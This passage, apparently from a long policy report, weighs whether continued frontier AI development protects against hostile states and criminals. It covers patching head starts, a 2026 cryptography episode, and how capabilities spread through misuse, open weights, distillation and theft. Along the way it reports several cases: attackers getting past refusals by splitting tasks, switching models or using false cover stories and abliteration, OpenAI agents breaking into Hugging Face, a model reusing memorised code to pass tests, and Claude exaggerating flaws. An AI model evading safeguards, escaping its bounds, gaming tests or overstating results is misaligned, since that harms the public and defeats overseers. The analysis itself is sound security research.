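The argument applies to a hostile state only if that state can build frontier models itself, and China is the main candidate. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* cites a estimate that Chinese models trail American ones by about seven months on average, based on release dates. Its author adds two months because American companies often wait longer than Chinese ones to release their best models. He estimates that the top American companies have about 16 times the computing power of their Chinese rivals, and thinks China would be considerably further behind if it could not learn from American work.

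Brookings says Chinese policymakers want to spread AI through factories, hospitals and government services, and AGI is not their goal. Rendall and his colleagues likewise see little sign so far that China is determined to race to superintelligence. This weakens the case for racing to AGI more than it weakens the fear of hostile use. GTG-1002 needed only a good programming assistant, and China's security agencies could want better hacking tools without wanting AGI.

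Most other hostile states cannot train a frontier model. Iranian actors used Claude to build a malicious browser extension. If American companies stopped improving their models, these states would have to look elsewhere for a supplier, as criminal gangs would.

### Criminals, who need a supplier

Ransomware gangs use models that others sell, release or fail to guard. They would not build AGI themselves if OpenAI stopped trying to. The argument therefore depends on different claims about criminals than about a state like China.

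| Premise | Applied to a rival state | Applied to criminals |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody will build it | The state can keep advancing after the leaders stop | Some other developer keeps advancing, and its models reach criminals |
| Those who stop are more careful | American developers are more careful than the rival's | The developers who stop guard their models better than those who remain |
| Hostile groups carry on | The state trains new models | Gangs keep the models they have and take up any new ones they can get |
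| Resistance needs equal AI | The state may keep its best models secret, so defenders must build their own | Defenders can often get the same models, but may need them sooner |

The strongest case for this argument starts from open-weight models. Hindustan Times' *Will the AI frenzy add up to anything?* argues that people worldwide are advancing AI in ways the United States cannot control. The hardware needed to run an advanced Chinese model and alter it at will costs about $300,000, and the column predicts that the price will fall. It concludes that American laboratories must keep working, if only to understand capabilities that are coming anyway. Hindustan Times' *The Jensen Huang Panic* adds that defenders need the latest tools before hackers get them.

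If American companies stopped and Chinese ones kept releasing stronger open-weight models, criminals would get better tools every few months, but so would hospitals and banks, because anyone can download the models. Defenders with equal AI might still lose, since a hospital takes longer to install a patch than a gang takes to run an attack. They would no longer get the head start they have when a company gives its best model to trusted defenders first. That is a good reason to want a careful developer at the frontier, but a head start can help at any level of capability, so this version of the argument gives no particular reason to continue to AGI.

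If every frontier developer stopped instead, criminals would keep the models they already had. They would go on improving the scaffolding around them and probably become more dangerous for a while. Defenders could use the same models to fix old software without facing a new generation of attack tools every few months. Which of these two futures is more realistic depends largely on whether open-weight developers could keep advancing without frontier developers to follow.

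### Slowing down without giving up

Critics of Amodei's proposal often respond as though he had asked companies to stop for good. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar did propose a permanent ban. Their bill, introduced on 23 September 2026, covers AI that matches or exceeds people across a broad range of tasks and carries prison sentences of up to twenty years. It would direct the government to seek international agreements but could not bind China. The warning about hostile states applies far more directly to that bill than to a slowdown of a year or two.

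Whether a slowdown would also forfeit the lead depends partly on the size of the lead. If American companies worked at half speed for a year, they would make six months of progress, and a rival that kept up its pace would gain six months on them. A seven-month lead would shrink to one month, but with a lead of three months, the low end of Sacks's estimate, the Americans would end up three months behind.

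The ChinaTalk article argues that China probably would not keep up its pace, because its companies would have less American work to learn from. It predicts that limits on American companies' computing power or research methods would erase much of the American lead but probably not all of it. Hal Brands, a foreign policy scholar, also argues in the American Enterprise Institute's *The US Can Slow Down AI and Stay Ahead of China* (2026) that the United States can slow down and stay ahead if it gets serious about securing Chinese restraint in return.

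The best reply is that slowdowns may be hard to keep short or mutual. John Strand, who owns a security firm, told TechRadar that slowing down works only if each side believes the other will too. Each side also has to guess what the other is doing in secret. These are reasons to insist on verification and a review date, but they don't justify going as fast as possible.

### Who counts as careful?

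The second premise compares developers as they are now, when it should compare how they would behave in a race. A company that tests its models for six months when it has a comfortable lead may cut that to six weeks when a rival is about to overtake it. The escape of OpenAI's agents into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026 showed that even a company with a large safety staff can lose track of what its models are doing. Thornhill, in *Going faster will only slow AI down*, warns that a disaster could set off a public backlash and excessive regulation, in which case hurrying would have slowed the leaders down.

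Supporters of building AGI can answer that the careful side only has to be more careful than whoever would replace it. One consultant quoted by TechRadar says that OpenAI and Anthropic already devote far more to safety than their competitors do. If that is right, removing those two would lower the average safety standard among frontier developers, even though both are open to criticism.

Smaller companies doubt the motives of those who offer to stop. Nick Frosst of the AI company Cohere told the American broadcaster NPR that a privately coordinated slowdown would lock in the advantage of a few large laboratories. Four customers have sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies illegally agreed to slow down. A company can want a slowdown because it is careful, because it is ahead, or both, so its willingness to stop is weak evidence that it would be careful if it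 continued.

### An argument for any speed

Somebody hostile will always be working on AI, so the argument seems to imply that a country should go faster however large its lead is. A country three months ahead must hurry because its rival is close, and even one three years ahead must hurry because it might never regain a lost lead. Waller comes close to saying this in *AI is America's strategic asset China plans to dominate*, where he writes that America cannot accept a peer competitor and must always dominate. Chinese planners who distrust the United States could use the same reasoning, and if both governments accept it, both will speed up, perhaps without either getting further ahead.

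A supporter can avoid this by saying how large a lead is enough. Aschenbrenner does something similar when he proposes using part of the lead to work on safety. But the argument then supports keeping a lead of, say, nine months, rather than racing in general. A country that already has that lead could slow down until the gap began to close.

### Is it an arms race?

Katja Grace, who studies the future of AI, argued in *Time* in May 2023 that AI development is not a classic arms race. In a classic arms race, each side does better by arming, whatever the other does. But an unsafe AI system could destroy the side that built it along with everyone else. Going slowly may then be the best choice even for a country that cares only about itself and expects its rival to hurry.

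A careful country could reduce the total risk of catastrophe by taking its time to build AGI, even if a more reckless rival then becomes more likely to build it first. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the careful country has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe if it hurries and comes first, and a 5% chance if it takes its time and still comes first. The rival has a 30% chance of causing one if it comes first. Hurrying gives the careful country an 80% chance of coming first, while taking its time gives it a 50% chance. The total risk is then 22% if the careful country hurries and 17.5% if it takes its time.

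Thiessen would object that a Chinese victory is a disaster in itself, even if the AI works perfectly. If such a victory is as bad as a catastrophe, hurrying carries a 36% risk of disaster and taking time carries a 52.5% risk, so the country should hurry. With these numbers, the two choices are equally good when a Chinese victory is as bad as a 45% chance of catastrophe. People who agree about every technical fact can still disagree about that figure, and many in the debate have never stated theirs.

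Other critics, from the field of international relations, object to treating AI as a contest for military supremacy at all. They point out that most wars are limited and that political will often matters more than technology. The United States was far ahead of the Taliban in every kind of weapon but still withdrew from Afghanistan in 2021. These critics also fear that a government that treats every advance in AI as a threat will push its rivals to do the same, creating the race it was worried about. They would rather governments focused on specific risks, such as the unrestricted release of models with dangerous capabilities.

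Their example from Afghanistan is of limited use for cyberattacks, because an attacker with a small technical advantage can empty a database without occupying any territory. Their advice to be specific is more helpful. A government that wants to protect hospitals from ransomware needs to know which models can break into a hospital's network, who can get hold of them and how soon the hospital can install its patches. It could be a year ahead of China on every general test of AI and still not know any of this.

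## Using the strongest models to repair software first

Anyone with better AI than their attackers can use that lead to repair software first. Suppose a developer builds a model that is unusually good at finding flaws and at first gives it only to defenders. The defenders search important programs with it and privately report the flaws to the owners, who write patches. If users install the patches before attackers have an equally good model, most of the flaws the attackers then find will be useless to them.

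Repairing software first is the most concrete way a lead in AI could protect people. The lead needs to last only months, and the repairs defend against criminals as well as states.

### From a flaw to an installed patch

Checking a suspected software flaw now takes longer than finding it, because models report flaws that do not exist. Claude exaggerated its findings when the GTG-1002 spies used it and can do the same for defenders, so someone has to reproduce each flaw before asking for a fix.

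Reporting a flaw is simple when one company makes the program. But a flaw in a shared component may affect thousands of products, and anyone told early could leak it. Writing the patch can take an afternoon or several months, depending on how much other code relies on the faulty part.

Installing patches is often the slowest step. Rob Joyce, who once ran the US National Security Agency's (NSA) hacking group, warned in September 2025 that patching could not keep up with the discovery of flaws. According to SC Media's *AI identifying weakness is only part of challenge*, he thought that a company like Google might patch quickly, but that much technology is outdated or unsupported, or belongs to organisations without the staff to update it. Attackers can also study a published patch to find the flaw it fixes, then exploit that flaw before users install the patch.

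All of this happened in October 2026 with PHP2Shell, a pair of critical flaws in PHP, the programming language behind an estimated 70% of the web. Researchers at the security firm Calif found them with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and another firm, Wiz, found them separately. PHP's developers released emergency patches on 21 October. Attempts to exploit the flaws then surged, and some organisations took their sites offline, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Restricts AI Research Into Breaking Encryption*. Defenders had found the flaws and written the fix, as the plan requires, but many users still had to install it before attackers reached them. Since two teams found the same flaws, a hostile team might have found them too. Calif used a weaker model than GPT-6 Astra, which suggests that finding critical flaws does not always require the strongest model available.

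### Glasswing and Daybreak

Anthropic put the plan into practice in April 2026. It offered Claude Mythos Preview to selected defenders through Project Glasswing instead of releasing it to the public. Mythos was the first model to finish AISI's 32-step network attack. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic's AI finds a theoretical way to attack quantum-resistant encryption* (2026) describes Mythos as available only to vetted organisations. OpenAI has its own programme for defenders, called Daybreak.

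The number of flaws such a programme finds is a poor measure of how much it protects anyone. A thousand flaws in a browser that updates itself may be harmless within weeks, while ten in hospital equipment could stay open for years. The share of flaws that users have patched is more informative but hard to measure. A company knows how many reports it sent and which patches came out, but it usually can't see how many machines have installed them.

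Independent checks are also difficult while the flaws are unpatched, because publishing the details would help attackers. A company can publish a digital fingerprint of each report immediately and the report itself after the patch. That proves when the company knew about a flaw, but outsiders can't judge how serious it was until the report is published.

The choice of partners for early access also matters. Large technology firms can act on a report quickly, and when one of them fixes a widely used component, everyone who installs the update benefits. A small hospital with nobody to run the model gains little from early access. It needs the finished patch and someone to install it.

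### What a seven-month head start is worth

As an illustration, suppose defenders have a head start of seven months, close to the estimated average gap between American and Chinese models, and users patch half of the remaining unpatched systems every *h* months. After *t* months, the share still unpatched is 2^(−*t*/*h*).

| Time to fix half of what remains | Still open after 7 months | If writing the patch uses up 3 of the 7 months | With a 14-month head start |
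|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1% | 6% | Less than 0.1% |
| 3 months | 20% | 40% | 4% |
| 12 months | 67% | 79% | 45% |

A seven-month head start lets the fastest group patch nearly all its systems but leaves two-thirds of the slowest group's systems vulnerable. Patching twice as fast has the same effect as doubling the head start. If the slowest group halved its patching time from twelve months to six, 45% of its systems would still be vulnerable after seven months, the same share as after fourteen months at the old speed. A government can therefore protect slow organisations without better AI by paying for technicians and replacement equipment instead of trying to extend the lead.

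Even if each machine has just under a 1% chance of still being open, attackers can find many targets. If a million machines run the faulty program, a gang that scans the internet will find about 8,000 of them open. A spy who wants one particular network also has many chances to get in. If the network contains fifty systems, each with its own flaw and the same chance of being open, there is about a 32% chance that at least one is open. At 20% per system, it is almost certain.

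### The cryptography episode

In late 2026 AI companies found weaknesses in the mathematics behind cryptography rather than in a particular program, which made the repairs much harder. Cryptography scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it, and provides digital signatures, which show who produced a message or a software update. Both uses rely on mathematical problems that are easy to set and very hard to solve. RSA, one of the most widely used methods, depends on the difficulty of splitting a huge number into its prime factors.

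A large enough quantum computer, which calculates with quantum particles instead of bits, could break RSA. Nobody has built one that large, but the US standards agency NIST has already adopted *post-quantum* methods designed to withstand such an attack. Two of these, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, use *lattices*, which are grids of points in many dimensions. ML-KEM lets two computers agree on a secret key, and ML-DSA produces signatures.

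Mythos Preview had already had some success with this kind of mathematics. In July 2026 Anthropic reported that the model had found a better attack on HAWK, a lattice signature method that NIST was considering. Earlier researchers had proved that a certain symmetry in the lattice would permit an attack if it could be found efficiently, but they did not know whether it could. Anthropic said Mythos Preview found a usable symmetry in about 60 hours of work, after an extensive literature review and many computational experiments, with occasional guidance from people.

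Anthropic estimated that the work needed to recover a key for the smallest version of HAWK had fallen from 2^64 to 2^38, making the attack about 67 million times easier. The Hacker News (2026) reported that the larger versions were still impractical to attack. Doubling the size of HAWK's keys would restore its old level of security but remove much of its appeal, and its designers withdrew it. This was close to an ideal case for defenders because HAWK was still only a candidate.

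The next results caused much more alarm. On Friday 27 November the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that a major breakthrough in theoretical code-breaking was coming but would not endanger systems in use. Two days later Steve Weis, a security engineer at Anthropic, posted a link to the website of a new body, the Cryptography Incident Review Group. Speculation had already spread by the time he explained that the group was independent and that he was not announcing anything.

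On 30 November Anthropic published four papers on lattices, with results its researchers had found using unreleased Claude models. One paper introduced a quantum algorithm for some of the problems behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA. The algorithm is *asymptotically* faster than earlier ones, meaning that it overtakes them once the problem is large enough. It is far slower at the sizes people use, and Anthropic tried and failed to extend it to a practical attack. The company still lost some long-term confidence in *structured* lattices, whose extra algebraic patterns make ML-KEM and ML-DSA efficient. According to The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026), the other three papers increased Anthropic's confidence in unstructured lattices, which lack those patterns.

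The review group, a panel of 21 cryptographers who had seen the work in advance, calculated that breaking today's standards this way would take at least 10³⁰¹ quantum operations, though it expected researchers to improve the attack. It advised everyone to keep moving to post-quantum methods, because a quantum computer could break the older ones with far less effort. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre gave the same advice, according to MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration*. Some cryptographers were annoyed by how the release was handled. Nadim Kobeissi, who had received an early copy, asked why Anthropic had let an "uncontrolled fear cycle" develop and left it to outsiders to reassure people.

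Rumours went much further than the papers. According to Garattoni, in *IAs podem ter conseguido quebrar métodos de criptografia*, the most persistent was that the companies had found a way to break RSA-2048, a common version of RSA. In related work published on 23 November, researchers showed how AI-assisted optimisation could make a theoretical quantum attack on RSA-2048 more efficient. People feared an attack that would work now, but this one needs a quantum computer far beyond any that exists, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Experts Urge Firms to Continue PQC Transition Amid Anthropic Rumors* explains.

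On the same day as Anthropic's release, the news site The Information reported that Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, had told researchers in an internal message to stop using the company's models on problems whose solutions could break encryption, and had warned that a breakthrough could "melt the internet". A small group reportedly continued OpenAI's cryptography work. OpenAI has not confirmed the message.

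The US government made its own announcement on 2 December, when the NSA, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD) disclosed that AI companies had made discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography in use. The agencies judged that these "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*), but did not name the methods affected. The NSA separately urged the operators of the government's most sensitive networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, and suggested RSA with longer, 3,072-bit keys as a stopgap for systems that cannot move yet. This suggests that its experts do not think RSA is broken at every key size, though the security of shorter keys remains in doubt.

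Outsiders struggled to interpret this. In *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, experts told Geller (2026) that there was no evidence AI had cracked modern encryption. ABC News' *Tech firms back US call to upgrade encryption systems* (2026) quoted Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, who wrote that he had been briefed and that "it's a big deal".

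Three days later Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement that each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics, are unrelated to the lattice papers, and do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. Neither company named the affected methods or explained how it had found the weaknesses. So the companies had found something more serious than the results in the lattice papers, but they have not confirmed the rumour about RSA-2048.

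### Early warning or new danger?

Supporters of building AGI can claim the episode as a success for early warning. The weaknesses had always been there, and companies that wanted to fix the problem found them and told the government, which gave defenders a reason to hurry. Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to move their own systems to post-quantum methods by mid-2027, several years ahead of schedule. Supporters also cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who argues that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. Her argument gets some support from the fact that two companies found weaknesses separately, but both are at the frontier, so this is weak evidence of what a less advanced developer could find.

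Opponents can reply that frontier research produced the danger, since a mathematical weakness harms nobody until someone discovers it. Now at least two companies know how to exploit one, and CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* raises the possibility that hackers could steal such discoveries. At least one criminal has already tried to access an unreleased Claude model. Every rival also learned from the public warning that there was something to find. The three US agencies expect cybercriminals and adversaries to acquire these AI capabilities, according to The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography*.

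Repairing software also cannot protect data that somebody has already copied. The NSA warns that adversaries are collecting encrypted information now to read later. If a spy service records a message today and learns to break the encryption in five years, upgrading the encryption in the meantime will not protect that message. This matters a great deal for a list of informants but hardly at all for a card number that expires in three years.

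The two sides mainly disagree about how soon somebody else would have found the same weaknesses. If a hostile state would have found them on its own in 2029, the warning gave defenders about two years to prepare. If nobody would have found them for twenty years without frontier AI, the companies brought the danger forward by most of that time, and most US agencies would have been safe before anyone discovered the problem, because they must finish moving to post-quantum methods by 2035. Outsiders cannot tell which case is closer to the truth while the details are secret, though there are good reasons for the secrecy.

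### Old machines, tired maintainers and locked-out defenders

Some systems cannot be patched. MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems* reports that the hardware and built-in software a device uses to check its own updates may be difficult or impossible to change after purchase. If a tenth of the systems in the seven-month illustration could not be patched, no head start could bring the share still open to attack below 10%.

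Owners can isolate such machines and watch them closely until they can replace them. They can also require new equipment to be *crypto-agile*, meaning they can swap one cryptographic method for another without rebuilding the whole system. Both measures help but cost money. Free Press Journal's *AI Fear* reports a warning from Chris Hickman of the security company Keyfactor that critical infrastructure and organisations with few resources may not be able to move fast enough. These are often the places where an attack would hurt people most.

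Maintainers, the people who look after a program's code, can also have too much to fix, because many widely used programs depend on a few volunteers. If a team can fix six flaws a week and an AI model finds ten real ones a week, 120 known flaws will be waiting after thirty weeks. That list would be valuable to a thief, so finding flaws much faster than people can fix them may leave users worse off.

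AI can both find flaws and write patches, which should shorten the queue. People who report a flaw can attach a tested fix, and a programme can pay experienced programmers to review fixes for the volunteers. A person still has to decide whether a change is safe for everyone who uses the software, and a bad patch can shut down a hospital just as an attack can.

Restrictions can also keep defenders from using the tools they need. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face's responders turned to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. They found that GLM-5.2 succeeded where several leading hosted models struggled, according to International Business Times' *Washington Wants To Limit Chinese AI Models* (2026). Safeguards may be part of the reason, because an investigator has to show the model the intruder's commands and ask what they do, and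 an attacker might type the same thing.

Developers could address this by vetting defenders in advance and giving them versions with fewer safeguards. That works best for organisations that expect trouble and have time to apply. A small firm that has just discovered a break-in may not have been vetted, so developers would also need a way to approve people within hours. The responders' use of GLM-5.2 shows that open-weight models can protect people when the strongest models don't help, but criminals can download the same model.

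### Does better AI favour attackers or defenders?

Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe argued in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019) that growing capabilities on both sides can favour attackers at first and defenders later. One of their examples is the search for software flaws. Attackers find some flaws that defenders have missed when both sides search badly, but defenders find nearly all of them once both sides search very well.

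A simple calculation shows why this happens and what it depends on. Suppose each side finds any given flaw with probability *q*, independently of the other, and defenders fix a share *f* of the flaws they find. Attackers can then use a share *q*(1 − *fq*) of all flaws.

| Share of found flaws that defenders fix | Each side finds 10% | Each side finds 50% | Each side finds 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of them | 9% | 25% | 9% |
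| 40% of them | 10% | 40% | 58% |

If defenders fix everything they find, the danger rises until each side finds half of the flaws, then falls. If they fix less than half of what they find, each improvement in searching leaves attackers more flaws to exploit. The numbers are invented, and the calculation ignores any head start, but it suggests that whether better models help defenders or attackers can depend on the share of flaws people fix.

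Andrew Lohn and Krystal Jackson reached a compatible result with more detailed models in *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields* (2022). They found that getting better at finding flaws could help attackers more than defenders, and that software for writing attacks would be more useful than software for writing patches. Installing patches faster could matter more than either. Their work predates today's AI agents, which can do all of these jobs far better than the tools of 2022, so it is a better guide to which step matters than to whether attackers or defenders are ahead now.

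Nobody has measured whether attackers or defenders gain more across the whole internet, and a single figure would probably be misleading because the effect depends on how quickly each organization can patch. A cloud company that can install a patch overnight gains from a model that finds more flaws, but a water utility that updates its equipment once a year may be less safe because of the same model, even if defenders get it first.

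## How capabilities built by the leaders reach hostile hands

Defenders' head start in patching lasts only until attackers have an equally good model. Attackers can misuse a leading developer's own service, steal its model, download an open-weight model that has caught up, or get a model from a rival company that trained it on the leader's answers. Misuse and theft involve no lag, while the other two routes usually take months.

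### Misusing a company's own service

The easiest way to use a frontier model for crime is to open an account or steal someone else's. The attacker gets each new model at the same time as other customers and only has to hide the purpose of the requests. The GTG-1002 operators did this by splitting their attacks into tasks that looked harmless.

Hacking with AI now takes little skill. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* tested Claude Code on "capture the flag" challenges, in which a player breaks into a practice system to retrieve hidden text. The researchers' instructions contained no real knowledge of hacking, and a person stepped in only when a process hung. The AI solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. Fairly skilled people using 2025 chatbots had failed some of the same challenges. The researchers add that such exercises leave out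 any help AI gives defenders.

The main obstacle is that the company can see what its users type. It can train the model to refuse, ban accounts, and keep its best hacking models for vetted customers. In August 2026 OpenAI gave vetted defenders GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.6 Sol with fewer restrictions, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). That summer, the research organisation Epoch AI judged in *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* that only such controls kept the hacking abilities of Mythos and GPT-5.6 Sol from the public, because open-weight models had not yet matched them.

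A model's refusal protects people only if the attacker can't switch to another model that will comply. In July 2026, the security company Palo Alto Networks documented a case in which a Chinese-speaking attacker tried to use Claude and OpenAI's models for an automated hacking campaign, and both refused. The attacker then turned to DeepSeek, which needed only a single command from a messaging app to scan for targets, research their flaws and attack them. *DeepSeek Ran Autonomous Cyberattacks That Claude and OpenAI Safety Controls Blocked*, a summary of the case, presents it as the first real-world proof that safety controls help defenders, but it is at least as good evidence of their limits, since the attacker found a substitute.

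### Open-weight models that catch up

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes the misuse risk from publishing a dangerous model's weights as persistent and irreversible, because the developer permanently loses the ability to monitor or ban users. Open weights also have benefits, such as letting a hospital run a model on its own machines without sending patients' data to anyone.

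When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026, it said it would hold back the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). One observer told Baptista and Chen of Reuters that he knew of no Chinese laboratory that had publicly given safety as a reason for such a delay before. Z.ai also planned to reserve the most sensitive functions for verified users. It then released the 320-billion-parameter model's weights under a licence that permits almost any use, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

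When Anthropic tested the model's safeguards that September, GLM-5.3 refused plainly harmful requests but complied with 64% of them when the researchers added a false cover story, according to Realtid's *Kinesisk AI hackade nätverk i test*. People who have the weights can do without the cover story by using *abliteration*, which finds and suppresses the pattern of internal activity that accompanies a refusal. Anthropic did this to GLM-5.3 and found that the model could still do most of its normal work (Kumari, 2026, *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*). In another test, a smaller version of the model combined two publicly known flaws into a working attack. This took the model eight hours, required 20 minutes of a person's attention and cost $20.40.

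After Z.ai released the earlier GLM-5.2 in June, hackers on Russian-language forums discussed how easily they could get around its safeguards, according to GuidePoint Security's *China's new open source model accelerates AI hacking threat*. But a consultant at the same company said that much of the AI-written attack code in circulation was not very good.

Open-weight models can spread the leaders' capabilities only after catching up with them, and that delay is the main obstacle to the spread. Governments add few obstacles of their own. The White House's voluntary scheme for reviewing the cyber risks of some closed frontier models does not cover open ones, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*.

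### Distillation

A developer that is behind can catch up faster by learning from the leader's model. In *distillation*, it sends the leader's model a huge number of questions, records the answers and any visible reasoning, and trains its own model to imitate them. The developer skips much of the trial and error that taught the leader's model to solve those problems.

Anthropic says that the Chinese company Alibaba exchanged more than 151 million messages with Claude in three months. An episode on China's AI industry from 80,000 Hours, a career-advice non-profit, mentions the case. The episode's writer favours slowing AI down if safety requires it. The episode also cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that distillation (training one model on another's outputs) closes about half the gap between American and Chinese models and helps Chinese companies as much as having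 four times as many chips would.

Those figures fit others in the episode. On computing power alone, Chinese models should be about 13 months behind, but they are about six and a half months behind. If every fourfold difference in computing power is worth six and a half months, a sixteenfold American advantage produces a 13-month lag. Distillation worth a fourfold increase in chips would then halve the lag.

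People disagree about how good the copies are. A White House memorandum of April 2026 said that models made by unauthorised distillation don't match the originals, although they can appear to on selected tests. *Chinese models are sometimes better even if distilled* offers a counterexample in GLM-5.1, which was allegedly distilled from Anthropic's Opus 4.6 but outperformed it on a private test that involved rediscovering real flaws, including one that had allowed account takeovers at a major American bank. However, The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, fails at the hardest attacks, since a student model cannot copy answers that its teacher refuses to give.

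Leaders can block accounts that send questions in bulk, hide the model's reasoning, and keep their strongest models from the public. But a company collecting solved programming problems can look much like any other large customer. A criminal gang gains nothing from distillation until the company that made the copy releases it or sells access to it.

### Theft

A thief who steals a model's weights gets everything the developer trained into it, possibly before the public knows the model exists. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a RAND report by Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, lists 38 ways to steal weights, including bribery and attacks through unknown software flaws. It describes five levels of security. The lowest should stop amateurs, the third should stop criminal syndicates, and the fifth should withstand top-priority operations by the most capable states. The report recommends keeping all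 copies of the weights on a few closely watched systems and giving fewer people access to them.

The size of a model's weights also makes them harder to steal, because a developer can limit how fast data leaves the machines that hold them. At one byte per parameter, a model as large as GLM-5.3 takes up 320 gigabytes. Stealing it would take under four days at one megabyte per second, but more than a year at ten kilobytes per second, which gives the developer far longer to notice. Size alone would not stop a competent group, since the Russian-speaking spies of GTG-20006 removed hundreds of gigabytes from their victims.

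Research secrets are much easier to carry, since a useful training method might fit in a short document or an employee's memory. Metz reported in *A Hacker Stole OpenAI Secrets* (2024) that a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in early 2023 and took details of how the company designed its technology, but did not reach the systems where it built its models. The criminal who tried to get an unreleased Claude model in 2026 also failed.

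Stolen weights might not reach criminals. An intelligence service that stole them would have good reason to keep them to itself, and the theft might then stay secret for years. A gang that sold or leaked them would create a new open-weight model that did not lag behind the leaders' models, and its users could remove any safeguards.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

Researchers usually measure the lag by finding the earliest leading model that did as well as the follower on the same tests and counting the months between the two releases. AISI did this for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro with 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw or analysing a program, and with longer attacks on simulated networks. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also compared GLM-5.2 with earlier American models (CAISI, 2026).

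Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* explains the Cyber ECI, an index that combines about fifteen tests, most of which measure how well a model can write *exploits*, programs that take advantage of a flaw. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) uses Epoch AI's ordinary index, which covers general AI ability. *How far behind are open models* is also about general ability and compares results on nine public tests with results on eight that outsiders cannot see.

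| Measure | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|
| AISI, internal tests, January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI, short cyber tasks, 2026 | 4 months for GLM-5.2, 5 for DeepSeek V4-Pro |
| AISI, 32-step network attack, 2026 | Just under 7 months for GLM-5.2 |
| CAISI, cyber ability of GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| Cyber ECI, November 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| Edwards and Emberson, general ability | 4 months on average since January 2026 |
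| *How far behind are open models*, general ability | 4 to 6 months on public tests, 8 to 10 on private ones |

Other tests compare models without converting the difference into months, and in some the gap looks very small. Vals AI, a company that evaluates models, built two simulated company networks and set each model a series of goals. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol Daybreak, which only approved customers can use, achieved about 81% of the goals and a DeepSeek model achieved 73%, according to Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*, which draws on reporting by WIRED. A run cost $17 to $46 with OpenAI's model and $2 to $3 with DeepSeek's.

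The Chinese models even did better than the American ones in a test by the Israeli company A Security, Infosecurity Magazine reported in November. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93% of the planted flaws in every run, while the best of the five American models found 86% per run. GLM-5.3 was the only model to find every flaw at least once in three runs.

Yet in July, the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found a wide gap between Kimi K3 and the leading American models. On The Last Ones, the 32-step network attack, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and the best American models reached step 28.5. Irregular found that GLM-5.3 could complete three of 13 complex attacks at least once. In separate, non-identical tests, GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests,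 researchers say*, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon completed all twelve.

### Why the results differ

The gap between models depends largely on how much of the attack they have to plan. A Security's software gave each model a list of 100 leads to follow up. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) explains that Irregular's scenarios required a model to choose its own route and recover when an approach failed. Vals's results fit this pattern. In its harder scenario, where the model had to go through one company's network to reach another's, OpenAI's model achieved 27 of 31 goals and DeepSeek 21, a difference of 19 percentage points instead of eight.

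Partial credit can also hide a large difference between models. ExploitBench, a test based on 41 flaws in Google Chrome's JavaScript engine, awards points for each stage of an attack. Kimi K3 scored 32% but never reached the last stage, where the attacker can run any code on the target. The best American models reached it for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

The result also depends on which leading model the researchers choose for comparison. Anthropic found that GLM-5.3 produced complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench, against 56 for Claude Mythos Preview, a difference that chance could easily explain. But Mythos Preview was four months old when Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August, and Anthropic already had a successor, Mythos 5. GLM-5.3 was well behind Mythos 5 by Z.ai's own figures, scoring 54.4% against 78.0%, according to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US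 Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*.

Some models may have seen the answers in training. When Irregular planted flaws in open-source programs, GLM-5.3 used code it remembered from training to compare the altered program with the original in about 80% of the successful runs that researchers examined. Irregular has seen closed models do this too. Remembering training data may explain why open models look closer to the frontier on public tests than on private ones, but it cannot explain A Security's result, because the company built its test systems from scratch.

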